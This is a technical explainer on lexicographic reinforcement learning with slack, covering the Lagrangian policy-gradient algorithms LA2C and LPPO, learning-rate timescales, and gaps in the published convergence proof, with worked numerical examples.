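# Lexicographic policy gradients with slack: algorithms, convergence and results

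## Background: several rewards in order of priority

Lexicographic reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for tasks with several goals in a strict order of importance. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second only when the first is the same. A delivery robot with safety as its first goal and speed as its second would take the safer of two routes, and choose the faster one only if they were equally safe. Exact ties are rare, so many of these methods include slack, a set amount by which performance on a more important goal may fall below its best value to improve performance on a less important one. Lexicographic policy gradient methods train a single policy to follow this order by making many small adjustments to its parameters.

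### Reinforcement learning with one reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, moves to a new state s′ with a probability given by the transition function, and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state.

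The discounted return of a run is r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where r_t is the reward at step t. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one. The value v(s) of a state s is the expected return from s onwards under the policy π. The policy's objective J(π) is the average of v over the starting states, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy with the highest J. The action value q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of a, q(s, a) − v(s), measures how much better a is than the policy's average behaviour in s.

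Value-based methods estimate q for every action and take the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods work on the policy directly. They write it as a function π(a | s; θ) with adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and they move θ in the direction in which J rises fastest. That direction is the policy gradient, and the agent can estimate it from its own experience:

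∇J(θ) ≈ average over sampled steps of [advantage of a in s] × ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

The term ∇ log π(a | s; θ) is the parameter change that makes action a more likely in state s. Multiplying it by the advantage makes actions that did better than average more likely and actions that did worse less likely.

The true advantages are unknown, so most of these methods train a critic, which estimates future reward, alongside the policy, or actor. If V is the critic's estimate of v, then r + γV(s′) − V(s) measures how much better one step turned out than the critic predicted. When V is accurate, the expected value of this estimate equals the advantage. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) builds on two actor-critic algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) uses the estimate above with little change. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) multiplies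 each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. One version also subtracts a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the old, which keeps training stable.

### Several rewards in order

A multi-objective MDP replaces the single reward with m rewards, R_1 to R_m, each with its own discount factor. A policy then has m objectives, J_1 to J_m, in decreasing order of importance. Policy π is lexicographically better than policy π′ if it scores higher on the first objective where they differ, that is, if there is some k for which J_k(π) > J_k(π′) and J_i(π) = J_i(π′) for every i < k.

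*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates the rule with a four-step planning problem in which some moves carry a 0.1 probability of an unsafe outcome. From one starting state, the best policy goes left because it is safer, giving up a high reward on the right. From another, the two sides are equally safe, so the best policy goes right and collects the reward.

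No single reward function reproduces this ordering in full. Shakerinava and colleagues explain this by the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which the ordering violates. If one number measured the worth of each outcome, some lottery between a good safe outcome and an unsafe one would be worth exactly as much as a poorer safe outcome. But when any chance of the unsafe outcome outweighs everything else, every lottery with a positive chance of it ranks below the poorer safe outcome, and the lottery with no such chance ranks above it, so none ties with it. Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy the other axioms of expected utility always correspond to vectors of utilities in lexicographic order, whether or not they satisfy continuity. In a particular problem, a large enough weight on the first reward may still lead to the right policy, but no weight does so in every problem.

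### The definition with slack

One can construct the lexicographically optimal policies in stages. Li and Sun (2017), in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, write down the strict version: start with all policies, keep those that maximize the first objective, among these keep those that maximize the second, and continue to the end of the list. Slack loosens each stage. Let ε_i ≥ 0 be the slack for objective i. Then:

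Π_0 = the set of all policies

Π_i = the policies π in Π_{i−1} with J_i(π) ≥ M_i − ε_i, where M_i is the highest J_i of any policy in Π_{i−1}

A policy in the final set Π_m is a lexicographic optimum with slack, or an exact lexicographic optimum if every ε_i is zero. Skalse and colleagues use the same construction, but their printed subscripts are off by one. The step that builds set i + 1 refers to J_i and ε_i, so the first step would need an objective J_0, which does not exist. The indexing above corrects this. A designer has no reason to allow slack on the last objective, since no lower-priority objective could benefit, though a learner with limited capacity may still fall somewhat short of its best value.

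In an example of the definition, an agent makes one decision, choosing among three actions. The first reward measures safety and the second measures task performance.

| Action | Safety reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 1 |
| b | 9.5 | 6 |
| c | 4 | 10 |

Under strict priority, the agent chooses a because it has the highest safety reward. Π_1 therefore contains only the policy that always takes a, and the task reward has no effect on the choice, even though b's task reward is six times as high and its safety reward is only half a point lower.

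With a slack of 0.5 on safety, Π_1 grows to include every policy with an expected safety reward of at least 9.5, and the best of these for the task always takes b. Always taking c is far too unsafe, but a policy could take c occasionally because J is an average. A policy that takes a 11 times in 12 and c otherwise also has an expected safety reward of 9.5, but its expected task reward is only 1.75, against 6 for b.

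The definition measures slack from the best value in the set because comparing policies in pairs can produce a cycle. Suppose two policies tie on safety whenever they are within 0.5 of each other, and the task reward breaks the tie. Consider three policies with safety 10, 9.6 and 9.2 and task rewards 1, 2 and 3. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, since each pair ties on safety, but the first beats the third because their safety differs by 0.8. With the nested sets, only the policies with safety 10 and 9.6 remain after the first stage, and the one with safety 9.6 wins on task reward.

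Slack also differs from a threshold, which is a numerical level set in advance for an objective. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the user supplies a threshold for every objective except the last.

### Where the idea came from

The idea predates most of reinforcement learning. Dynamic programming solves decision problems with many stages recursively. *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (Mitten, 1974) replaced its numerical objective with a preference relation and gave conditions on the preferences under which the recursion still yields an optimal sequence of decisions. Mitten's models had a finite number of stages, and *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (Sobel, 1975) considered problems with infinitely many.

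Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) applied ordered criteria to learning agents in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is Leibniz's ass, which stands midway between two plates of food and starves because going to either plate leaves the other open to theft. They give the animal two objectives in order of priority: eat enough to stay alive, then lose as few plates as possible. Food beyond what it needs to survive earns no reward. Gábor and colleagues point out that a subordinate criterion is useful only when the main one has several optimal solutions. Without the cap on food, the second objective would therefore hardly ever matter.

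Gábor and colleagues tested the method on tic-tac-toe, with a win or a draw as the first criterion and a short game as the second. Against imperfect opponents, the learner with both criteria took about 3.3 steps to win, compared with about 4.2 for a learner with only the first. It also lost fewer games, but this is weaker evidence for ordered rewards because its estimates for the second criterion started at zero, which encouraged it to try new moves. When the single-criterion learner was given a standard exploration strategy, its results were comparable.

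Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib introduced slack, in the sense used here, in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015). They found a strict order too rigid because it forbids taking even a minimal risk for a large saving in cost. They tested their approach on route planning for a semi-autonomous car, using real street maps. While the driver is attentive, travel time comes first, with ten seconds of slack to favour roads where the car can drive itself. When the driver is tired, fatigue comes first. On a map of part of Boston, the resulting policy took the direct route when the driver was attentive and a longer, autonomous route when the driver was tired.

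All of these methods work with values of states and actions. Skalse and colleagues added policy gradient algorithms with convergence proofs, under the name of policy-based lexicographic reinforcement learning, or PB-LRL. Their motivating example is Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which Gábor and colleagues had already used in 1998. (The 1998 version puts self-defence above service to humans, the reverse of Asimov's order, which would make for a rather different robot.)

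### From single actions to whole policies

The value-based algorithms enforce priority one state at a time. In each state they estimate the action values for the first reward, discard every action that falls too far below the best, compare the remaining actions on the second reward, and so on. Li and Sun prove that this works without slack for problems with a finite horizon. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for learners that store a separate value for every state and action, if the tolerance in each state is positive and smaller than the smallest gap between two action values. Taken literally, that condition fails whenever two actions tie, because the smallest gap is then zero. They presumably mean the smallest nonzero gap, since without slack a second reward matters only when actions tie.

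The losses that slack allows add up over time. Suppose the agent chooses between a and b at every step, with γ = 0.99. A tolerance of 0.5 per decision allows b every time, and the total loss of safety is 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. Skalse and colleagues show that a tolerance of τ per state can reduce the first objective by up to τ / (1 − γ), and that this bound is tight.

Wray and colleagues avoid this accumulation by deriving each state's allowance from the total slack. If the whole policy may lose δ, each state may lose (1 − γ)δ. This keeps the total loss within δ, but it is much too strict when the loss would happen only once. Suppose the three-action choice comes up once, again with γ = 0.99 and a total slack of 0.5. The allowance is then 0.005, and the algorithm discards b, although b fits exactly within the total slack. It would still discard b if the task reward were 6,000 instead of 6,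 so the outcome can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the slack. Li and Sun criticize the algorithm on similar grounds, without giving an example, and leave an efficient method for slack as an open problem. Wray and colleagues describe the allowance as a worst-case guarantee that one can relax in practice, but relaxing it means the total loss is no longer guaranteed to stay within δ.

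Policy gradient methods are poorly suited to filtering actions. The policy is one function with shared parameters, so a step that makes b less likely in one state also changes the probabilities in other states, and the usual softmax output never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Filtering would also require accurate values for every action in every state, whereas the critic in a method such as A2C estimates only the value of states under the current policy. However, the method can estimate each objective J_j for the policy as a whole, along with its gradient, from the runs it already samples. The constraint therefore has to go on J_j, so the method improves J_i only while every higher-priority J_j stays within the slack of k_j, the value recorded once J_j had stopped improving. This agrees with the nested sets, which also measure slack on J, and it keeps b in the single-choice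 case. But the slack limits only the average loss across starting states. If a policy loses 50 points of safety from a starting state that comes up one time in a hundred, that loss lowers J_1 by only 0.5.

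## How the Lagrangian policy gradient works

PB-LRL splits the ordered list of objectives into a series of constrained problems, one per objective, and works on all of them in a single training run. Skalse and colleagues use K_i to denote the function that training maximizes for reward i. In the simplest version, K_i is the policy's objective J_i, while other versions replace J_i with a surrogate that makes training more stable.

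### The i-th subproblem

Suppose training has already dealt with objectives 1 to i − 1 and has reached the parameters θ′. Let k_j = K_j(θ′) be the recorded value of each of these objectives. The i-th subproblem is then:

maximize K_i(θ)

subject to K_j(θ) ≥ k_j − τ for every j < i

Here τ is the slack for the whole policy, and the same value applies to every constraint. The first subproblem has no constraints, so it is ordinary reinforcement learning on R_1. In the three-action example with a slack of 0.5, the second subproblem requires an expected safety of at least 9.5, and its solution is the policy that always takes b.

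Plain gradient ascent on the task reward would go straight past the limit of 9.5. PB-LRL therefore moves the constraints into the function it maximizes, a technique known as Lagrangian relaxation:

L_i(θ, λ) = K_i(θ) + Σ_{j<i} λ_j (K_j(θ) − k_j + τ)

Each λ_j ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on constraint j. The expression in brackets is the margin by which the policy meets the constraint, and it is negative when the policy violates it. The algorithm looks for a saddle point of L_i, where θ maximizes L_i and λ minimizes it. If a policy violates constraint j, raising λ_j lowers L_i without limit, so the policy at a saddle point must meet every constraint. If the policy meets constraint j with a positive margin, L_i is smallest at λ_j = 0, which removes that constraint's term from L_i.

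That argument fixes the policy first and then the multipliers, whereas the algorithm finds a good policy for the current multipliers and then adjusts them. Skalse and colleagues rely on Slater's condition to make the two orders give the same result. The condition requires at least one policy that satisfies every constraint by a positive margin. A positive τ guarantees such a policy, since K_j(θ′) = k_j is τ above the limit. With τ = 0 there may be no such policy, because k_j may be the maximum of K_j. Slater's condition is enough by itself only for concave problems, and expected reward is usually not concave in the parameters of a neural network.

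### The two updates

PB-LRL approaches the saddle point by taking small steps in both sets of variables:

θ ← Γ[θ + β_i (∇K_i(θ) + Σ_{j<i} λ_j ∇K_j(θ))]

λ_j ← max(0, λ_j + η (k_j − τ − K_j(θ))) for every j < i

The learning rates β_i and η set the step sizes. If a step takes θ outside the allowed region, Γ returns it to the nearest allowed point, which keeps the parameters bounded. In practice, the algorithm estimates every K and every gradient from sampled runs.

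The policy step follows the gradient of the current objective plus the gradient of each higher-priority objective, weighted by its multiplier. The multiplier step changes λ_j by η times the shortfall, k_j − τ − K_j(θ). With a safety limit of 9.5 and η = 0.01, a policy with an expected safety of 9 raises λ_1 by 0.005 per step, and one with 9.8 lowers it by 0.003. Because the multiplier adds up past shortfalls, safety can stay under the limit for some time before the weight on it is large enough. Skalse and colleagues accordingly claim safety only for the policy at the end of training.

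Without clipping at zero, λ_1 would become negative if the policy stayed well inside the limit for a long time, for example at a safety of 10. The policy step would then move against the safety gradient, training the agent to be less safe.

### The training loop

The algorithm starts with a policy, one critic and one multiplier per reward, and a starting state. It then repeats the following steps until the policy's parameters stop changing:

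1. **Act.** The agent samples an action from its policy and observes the next state s′ and the m rewards.
2. **Record.** For each objective i that is still changing, the algorithm overwrites k_i with the current estimate of K_i. If objective i has converged, the algorithm leaves k_i alone and, as Skalse and colleagues specify in the published version, switches the multipliers' learning rate η to a new value, η_i.
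3. **Update the critics and multipliers.** Critic i changes its parameters w_i by α δ_i ∇V_i(s), where α is the critics' learning rate and δ_i is the critic's one-step prediction error for reward i. Each multiplier takes the step given earlier.
4. **Update the policy.** The parameters θ take one step that covers all the subproblems together.
5. **Continue.** The agent carries on from s′, or from a new starting state if the run has ended.

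The recording rule also keeps constraint i inactive while objective i is still changing. During this time k_i equals the current K_i(θ), so the multiplier step is η(K_i(θ) − τ − K_i(θ)) = −ητ, which pushes λ_i down to zero and holds it there. Once k_i is fixed, the step becomes positive if K_i(θ) falls more than τ below k_i, and λ_i begins to rise.

The pseudocode does not specify how to decide that an objective has converged, and some tests can make the constraint ineffective. Suppose the test only checks whether the last few estimates of K_1 are close together. When work on the task starts to lower safety, K_1 is changing again, so the algorithm overwrites k_1 with the lower value. This lowers the limit as safety falls. An implementation can avoid this by fixing k_1 the first time the test passes, but an early plateau in training would then leave k_1 too low.

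The learning rates differ in how quickly they shrink as well as in size. The critics learn fastest, and the policy step sizes for lower-priority objectives shrink faster than those for higher-priority ones, which the convergence proof requires.

### One step for all the subproblems

Every subproblem changes the same parameters θ, so the algorithm can add the steps together. With three objectives, the total is:

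β_1 ∇K_1 + β_2 (∇K_2 + λ_1 ∇K_1) + β_3 (∇K_3 + λ_1 ∇K_1 + λ_2 ∇K_2)

The gradient of K_1 appears three times, once for its own subproblem and once as a constraint in each later one. Its total weight is β_1 + λ_1(β_2 + β_3). In the same way, ∇K_2 has the weight β_2 + λ_2β_3, and ∇K_3 has the weight β_3. For m objectives, the combined update is:

θ ← Γ[θ + Σ_i c_i ∇K_i(θ)], where c_i = β_i + λ_i (β_{i+1} + … + β_m)

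The last objective has no later ones to constrain, so c_m = β_m. The method is easy to add to existing software because each step is an ordinary policy gradient step on a weighted sum whose weights change during training. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) uses the two-objective version, with weights β_1 + λ_1β_2 and β_2. The first objective is the task reward, and the second is robustness to noise in the agent's observations.

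If β_1 = 0.1, β_2 = 0.01 and λ_1 = 10, then c_1 = 0.1 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.2 and c_2 = 0.01, so safety has twenty times the weight of the task. Half of the safety weight comes from the first subproblem and half from the constraint in the second.

In the three-action example, give the policy one parameter per action and let a softmax turn these into probabilities. The gradient of J for the parameter of action x is then π(x)(R(x) − J), the probability of the action times its advantage. If the three parameters are equal, each action has a probability of one third, expected safety is 7.83 and the expected task reward is 5.67. For action a, the safety gradient is (10 − 7.83)/3 = 0.72. The other entries follow in the same way:

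| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gradient | 0.72 | 0.56 | −1.28 |
| Task gradient | −1.56 | 0.11 | 1.44 |
| Combined step, with weights 0.2 and 0.01 | 0.129 | 0.112 | −0.241 |

Both gradients increase the probability of b. The safety gradient also increases the probability of a and decreases that of c, while the task gradient does the opposite. After weighting, the safety gradient has the larger effect on a and c, so the step makes a and b more likely and c less likely. The new probabilities of a, b and c are about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26. Expected safety rises to 8.27, while the expected task reward falls to 5.16.

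When the slack is meant to stay at a fixed size, the combined update can keep the policy from using all of it, because the safety gradient keeps its weight of β_1 even when the policy has room to spare and λ_1 = 0. With the learning rates above, safety always has at least ten times the weight of the task. At a ratio of exactly ten, a and b are equally good, because b's extra 5 points of task reward balance its loss of 0.5 points of safety. Starting from equal probabilities, with λ_1 = 0, constant learning rates and exact gradients, the policy would end up taking a and b half the time each, with an expected safety of 9.75 and an expected task reward of 3.5. Always taking b would give a task reward of 6 and still fit within a slack of 0.5. Raising λ_1 would only move the policy towards a. If β_2 shrinks faster than β_1, as the theory requires, the ratio grows without limit and the policy ends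 up always taking a.

This does no harm in the setting that Skalse and colleagues analyse, where τ shrinks to zero during training, so a is the correct answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also usually let τ shrink, but they allow other choices, such as a slack of 0.9k_1. Taken literally, this lets the policy give up nine tenths of the first objective if k_1 is positive. If the slack doesn't shrink, one remedy could be to drop the β_1 term once the algorithm has fixed k_1. The weight of safety relative to the task would then be λ_1 alone, and b would be the best action for any λ_1 between about 0.73 and 10.

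### LA2C and LPPO

Different choices of K_i in this scheme give different algorithms. Skalse and colleagues build two, lexicographic A2C (LA2C) and lexicographic PPO (LPPO). With only one reward, they reduce to ordinary A2C and PPO.

LA2C sets K_i = J_i and estimates the gradient from the advantages, as A2C does. Since the gradient for every reward contains the same factor, ∇ log π, the algorithm can combine the advantages first:

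step ≈ average over sampled steps of [c_1A_1 + … + c_mA_m] × ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

Here A_i is the estimated advantage of action a under reward i. The actor's update is otherwise the same as in A2C. LA2C adds the recorded values, the multipliers and a critic for each reward.

LPPO uses PPO's objective for each reward:

K_i = average of [ρ A_i − κ D]

Here ρ is PPO's probability ratio, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old policies, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is part of every K_i, so its total weight in the combined objective is κ(c_1 + … + c_m). This is 0.21κ in the example, and would be 1.11κ, about five times as much, if λ_1 rose from 10 to 100. A large multiplier therefore does not make the penalty negligible. When two objectives conflict, their advantages partly cancel while their penalties add up, so LPPO makes smaller policy changes.

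At the start of each batch, the new policy is the same as the old one, so the ratio is 1 and the penalty and its gradient are both zero. LPPO's first step on a batch therefore points in the same direction as LA2C's would with the same advantages, and the penalty has an effect only if the algorithm takes further steps on that batch.

PPO-Lagrangian, a common method for constrained reinforcement learning, also combines advantages using a multiplier. The version in *The Lagrange Algorithms*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage and divides the result by 1 + λ. The absolute values of the two weights therefore always sum to 1, so a rising multiplier shifts the balance towards safety without making the whole step larger. In PB-LRL, the weight on safety grows with λ_1 while the weight on the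 task stays the same, so the step can grow too. This matters less in the experiments of Skalse and colleagues, who train the networks with the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels a factor common to all the weights but preserves their ratio.

The formulas that supply the gradients are poor measures of how good a policy is. The average advantage of a policy's own actions is zero, so PPO's K_i is zero just after the policy has collected a batch, whether the policy is good or bad. The A2C estimate, the average of log π times the advantage, is zero in the example for both the uniform policy, with a safety of 7.83, and the policy that always takes a, with a safety of 10. Skalse and colleagues use the same symbol for the quantity that supplies the gradient and the quantity in the constraint. An implementation should keep the two quantities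 separate and compute k_j and the shortfall from an estimate of J_j, such as the average return of recent runs.

The scale of the rewards also affects the multipliers. If a designer multiplies every safety number by 100, including the slack, the shortfall is 100 times as large and λ_1 grows 100 times as fast. Because λ_1 multiplies a gradient that is also 100 times as large, the constraint's effect on the policy update grows 10,000 times as fast. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reran LPPO as a baseline, reports that LPPO's performance is sensitive to the multiplier settings and criticizes the need to fit LPPO's thresholds to the scale of the rewards.

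### In turn or all at once

The more obvious approach is to solve the subproblems in turn, training on safety until convergence, recording k_1, and only then starting on the task. Skalse and colleagues accept that this gives a correct solution, but object that it can be slow and need a lot of data when many different policies are optimal for the first objective, because the policy the first stage happens to find may be far from the one the second stage needs.

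A fourth action shows how this can happen. Let d be exactly as safe as a, with a task reward of 5. When a and d are equally likely, the safety gradient favours neither, so the first stage could settle on either one by chance. Suppose it settles on a and leaves d with a probability of 0.001. The softmax gradient multiplies each action's term by its probability, so the task gradient now favours d over a by only 0.008. With four equally likely actions, the difference was 1, about 125 times as large. The second stage can still find d, but progress is very slow at first. Simultaneous training includes a small task term from the first step, when d is still likely enough for that term to matter.

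*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications (2021)* describes an earlier algorithm that handles two prioritized objectives simultaneously. It uses an inner loop to find the direction in which to change the policy. In that loop, the critics learn fastest, followed by the direction for the first objective, the direction for the second, and finally the multipliers. An outer loop changes the policy once the directions have converged. PB-LRL has no such inner loop and updates its policy at every step.

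Training the objectives in turn has an advantage when the slack is fixed. The second stage has no separate β_1 term for safety, so it can use the full slack and move to b. Simultaneous training matches it only when the slack shrinks to zero.

Skalse and colleagues compared the two approaches in CartSafe, a simulation in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent earns more reward the higher the pole is, and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. The first priority was to minimize the cost and the second was to maximize the reward. They ran LA2C and LPPO with sequential and with simultaneous training, and with and without second-order derivatives in the loss, which describe how a gradient changes with the parameters.

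All the versions reached similar costs, and LA2C earned more reward than LPPO. Sequential training and second-order terms each made a modest difference to performance. This is only weak support for simultaneous training, since the sequential version did not fall far behind in a task where many policies keep the cart inside the safe region. However, with two objectives the sequential learner waits for only one earlier stage to finish, and any delay would add up with more objectives.

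## Learning rates on separate timescales and the convergence theorem

Simultaneous training updates the policy for every objective at once, before the higher-priority objectives have settled. Skalse and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it still reaches a lexicographic optimum, as training on the objectives in turn would. The proof relies on learning rates that shrink at different speeds, so that each subproblem proceeds as if the higher-priority ones were already solved. The proof also uses stochastic approximation, the theory of algorithms that take many small steps on noisy information.

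### Noisy steps and differential equations

Borkar (2008), in *Stochastic Approximation*, introduces the theory with an urn. Someone adds red and black balls one at a time, and the next ball is red with probability p(x), where x is the current fraction of red balls. If the urn holds n balls, the next one changes the fraction to:

x + (ξ − x) / (n + 1)

Here ξ is 1 for a red ball and 0 for a black one. Since ξ equals p(x) on average, the average change in x is (p(x) − x)/(n + 1), where 1/(n + 1) is the step size. The rest of the change is noise with mean zero. Once the urn holds many balls, x barely moves over the next hundred draws and most of the noise cancels out. The path of x then stays close to a solution of the differential equation dx/dt = p(x) − x, where the time t is the sum of the step sizes so far.

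The general scheme is x ← x + a_t (h(x) + noise), where a_t is the step size at step t. In policy gradient training, x is the parameters θ and h is the gradient ∇J. The updates can follow the equation ẋ = h(x) all the way to an equilibrium, a point where h is zero, only if the step sizes meet two conditions. Their sum must be infinite, because otherwise the updates cover only a finite stretch of the equation's time and may stop short of the equilibrium. Step sizes of 1/t², for example, add up to about 1.64, so if the gradient's norm never exceeds 1, the parameters can move at most about 1.64 from their starting point, apart from noise. The sum of the squared step sizes must also be finite, so that the total effect of the remaining noise shrinks to zero. With a constant step size, the parameters would keep jittering around the equilibrium. Step sizes of t^(−p) meet both conditions if p is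 above 0.5 and at most 1.

These conditions do not determine which equilibrium the algorithm reaches. Suppose p(x) is greater than x when most of the balls are red and less than x when most are black. The fraction of red balls then tends to either 0 or 1, and the first few draws largely determine which. Similarly, two training runs with identical settings can end at different local optima.

### Fast and slow variables

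Training an actor-critic method's critic to convergence after every change of policy would be slow. Updating the actor and critic in a single loop has a similar effect if the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's tends to zero. The actor is then the slow variable, because its step size shrinks faster, and the critic is the fast one. Deb and Bhatnagar (2021) explain in *N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* that the slow variable is almost constant on the fast timescale, while the fast variable has almost reached its equilibrium on the slow timescale.

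For example, let the critic's step size be t^(−0.6) and the actor's t^(−0.9). Over the ten thousand steps after the millionth, the critic's step sizes add up to about 2.5 and the actor's to about 0.04. The critic's total is about sixty times larger, so the critic can adapt while the policy changes little.

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a third timescale. In the algorithms that Deb and Bhatnagar describe, the critic updates fastest, followed by the actor and then the Lagrange multiplier. PB-LRL repeats the actor and multiplier timescales for every objective.

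### The order of the learning rates

All of PB-LRL's learning rates, α for the critics, β_i for the policy and η_i for the multipliers, must lie between 0 and 1 and meet both conditions on the sums. In addition, the ratios β_i/α, η_i/β_i and β_i/η_{i−1} must all tend to zero. From fastest to slowest, this gives the order:

α, β_1, η_1, β_2, η_2, …, β_m, η_m

The initial multiplier rate η_0 only has to be faster than β_1, so it can equal α. That leaves 2m + 1 distinct rates for m objectives. If they are powers of t, all the exponents have to fit between 0.5 and 1. Two objectives need five exponents, for example:

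| Rate | Exponent | Size after a million steps | Sum of the first million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.6 | 0.00025 | 626 |
| β_1 | 0.7 | 0.000063 | 208 |
| η_1 | 0.8 | 0.000016 | 75 |
| β_2 | 0.9 | 0.0000040 | 30 |
| η_2 | 1.0 | 0.0000010 | 14 |

The proof requires the ratio between neighbouring rates to grow without limit, but the ratio is only about four after a million steps and would take 10^20 steps to reach a hundred. With five objectives there are eleven rates, so evenly spaced exponents are less than 0.05 apart and neighbouring rates differ by less than a factor of two after a million steps. A designer can separate the rates from the start by multiplying the slower ones by small constants, but this makes the slow parts of training even slower.

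The multipliers also move very slowly. Take the three-action example, where b is half a point less safe than a but earns 5 more points of task reward. Without slack, the second subproblem favours a over b only when λ_1 exceeds 10. While the policy takes b, the shortfall is 0.5, so raising λ_1 from 5 to 10 requires values of η_2 that sum to 10. With η_2 = 1/t, the step count must grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A multiplier that stood at 5 after a thousand steps would reach 10 after 22 million. But the combined update also gives safety its own weight, β_1. With these exponents, the ratio β_1/β_2 is t^0.2, which reaches 10 after 100,000 steps, so the shrinking learning rates can enforce the priority long before the multiplier does.

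The slack τ must shrink faster than β_m, the slowest of the policy's rates. In the example, a slack of 0.5/t qualifies, and after a million steps it is 0.0000005, far smaller than the sampling error in any realistic estimate of safety. If chance makes the recorded value k_1 too high by 0.01, no policy can satisfy the constraint, and λ_1 keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues require the slack to shrink this fast to preserve Slater's condition in the limit, but the slack tends to zero, where the condition can fail.

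The published algorithm and the proof also use different multiplier rates. The algorithm switches η to η_i once objective i has converged, so it uses η_1 while optimizing the second objective. But η_1 is faster than the policy rate β_2, and the proof requires the multipliers to update more slowly than the policy. With a fast multiplier and a nearly fixed policy, λ_1 falls to zero if the policy strictly satisfies the constraint and grows without limit if the policy violates it. In neither case does λ_1 settle at a useful weight. An implementation can avoid this by switching to η_i, the rate the proof uses, as soon as objective i − 1 has converged.

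In their comparison with constrained methods, Skalse and colleagues used a constant Adam learning rate of 0.001 or 0.01, depending on the environment. Constant rates don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, so these experiments are evidence of how the algorithm performs in practice but don't test the theorem.

### The convergence theorem

Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues extends a convergence guarantee from one reward to several. It assumes that the rewards are bounded, that the policy is twice continuously differentiable in its parameters, that every K_i has the same form, and that each critic converges if the policy stays fixed. If, under some further conditions, the algorithm with a single reward converges to within ε_1 of the global optimum, then under the same conditions PB-LRL with m rewards converges to a global lexicographic optimum up to errors ε_1, …, ε_m. In a local version of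 the theorem, the policy only has to be nearly the best among similar policies at each stage.

These errors share a symbol with the slack in the definition of a lexicographic optimum, but the designer does not choose them. They arise because a critic may be unable to represent the true values and a policy network may be unable to represent the best policy. The policy network's limitation can also leave a duality gap, a difference between the best values of the Lagrangian problem and the constrained one. Slack does not add to the errors because it shrinks to zero.

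The proof is by induction on the objectives. For the first objective, the critics update fastest, so the proof treats them as already accurate for the current policy. The first Lagrangian, L_1, equals K_1 and has no multipliers, and the policy's steps for lower-priority objectives are slow enough to ignore. The method therefore reduces to the single-reward algorithm, which converges by assumption.

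For objective i, the proof assumes that the policy has reached a lexicographic optimum for objectives 1 to i − 1, up to the stated errors, and that their recorded values have converged. Their steps are faster, so the proof treats them as finished. The steps for objectives after i and the multiplier updates are slower, so the proof treats them as frozen. The policy then follows a noisy version of dθ/dt = ∇L_i(θ, λ), with Γ keeping θ inside the allowed region, and reaches a maximum of L_i for the current multipliers.

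The next step of the proof covers the multipliers, which change while the policy stays at its best response to them. Each multiplier follows the negative gradient of L_i. For a fixed policy, L_i is linear in the multipliers, so according to the proof they converge to a minimum. The policy and multipliers then form a saddle point, which solves the i-th subproblem up to the error ε_i. The argument repeats for each subproblem until i = m.

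### Gaps in the argument

The proof cites a standard theorem about multiple timescales, but such theorems normally give each timescale its own variable. Deb and Bhatnagar also require each variable to converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point when the slower variables are held fixed. PB-LRL moves the same θ at several speeds. On the fastest timescale, θ follows gradient ascent on K_1 alone. Without slack, the second objective matters only if K_1 has several maxima, in which case the equilibrium is not unique. The proof therefore needs a result about slow movement along a set of equally good policies.

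This slow movement works in simple cases. Let θ have two coordinates, x and y, with K_1 = −(x − y)² and K_2 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 3)². K_1 is highest everywhere on the line x = y, and the best point on that line for K_2 is (2, 2). The combined update moves θ towards the line at the rate β_1 and along it at the rate β_2. With the exponents in the table and no multipliers, θ is close to (1.97, 2.03) after a million steps and converges to (2, 2). A general proof would have to show that the same happens for a neural network, where the set of equally good policies can have a complicated shape.

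A second gap is in the step from stationary points to maxima. Gradient ascent can stop wherever the gradient is zero, so the proof has to show that such a stationary point of L_i is a maximum. It relies on invexity, which for a function being maximized means that every stationary point is a global maximum. Skalse and colleagues argue that K_1 must be invex because gradient ascent on it converges to a global optimum, that the other K_i must be too because they have the same form, and that L_i must be as well because it is a weighted sum of the K_i plus a constant.

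Convergence to a global optimum does not imply invexity. The function −(x² − 1)² has a stationary point at 0 that is not a maximum, yet noisy gradient ascent moves away from it and ends at 1 or −1, both global maxima. The step from the individual terms to their sum also fails. Consider:

K_1 = −log(1 + (x + 3)²)

K_2 = −log(1 + (x − 3)²)

Each function is invex, since the only stationary point of K_1 is its maximum at −3 and the only one of K_2 is its maximum at 3. Their sum simplifies to −log(x⁴ − 16x² + 100), which has stationary points at 0 and at about ±2.83. The sum is −4.61 at 0 and −3.58 at the other two, so the stationary point at 0 is not a maximum and the sum is not invex.

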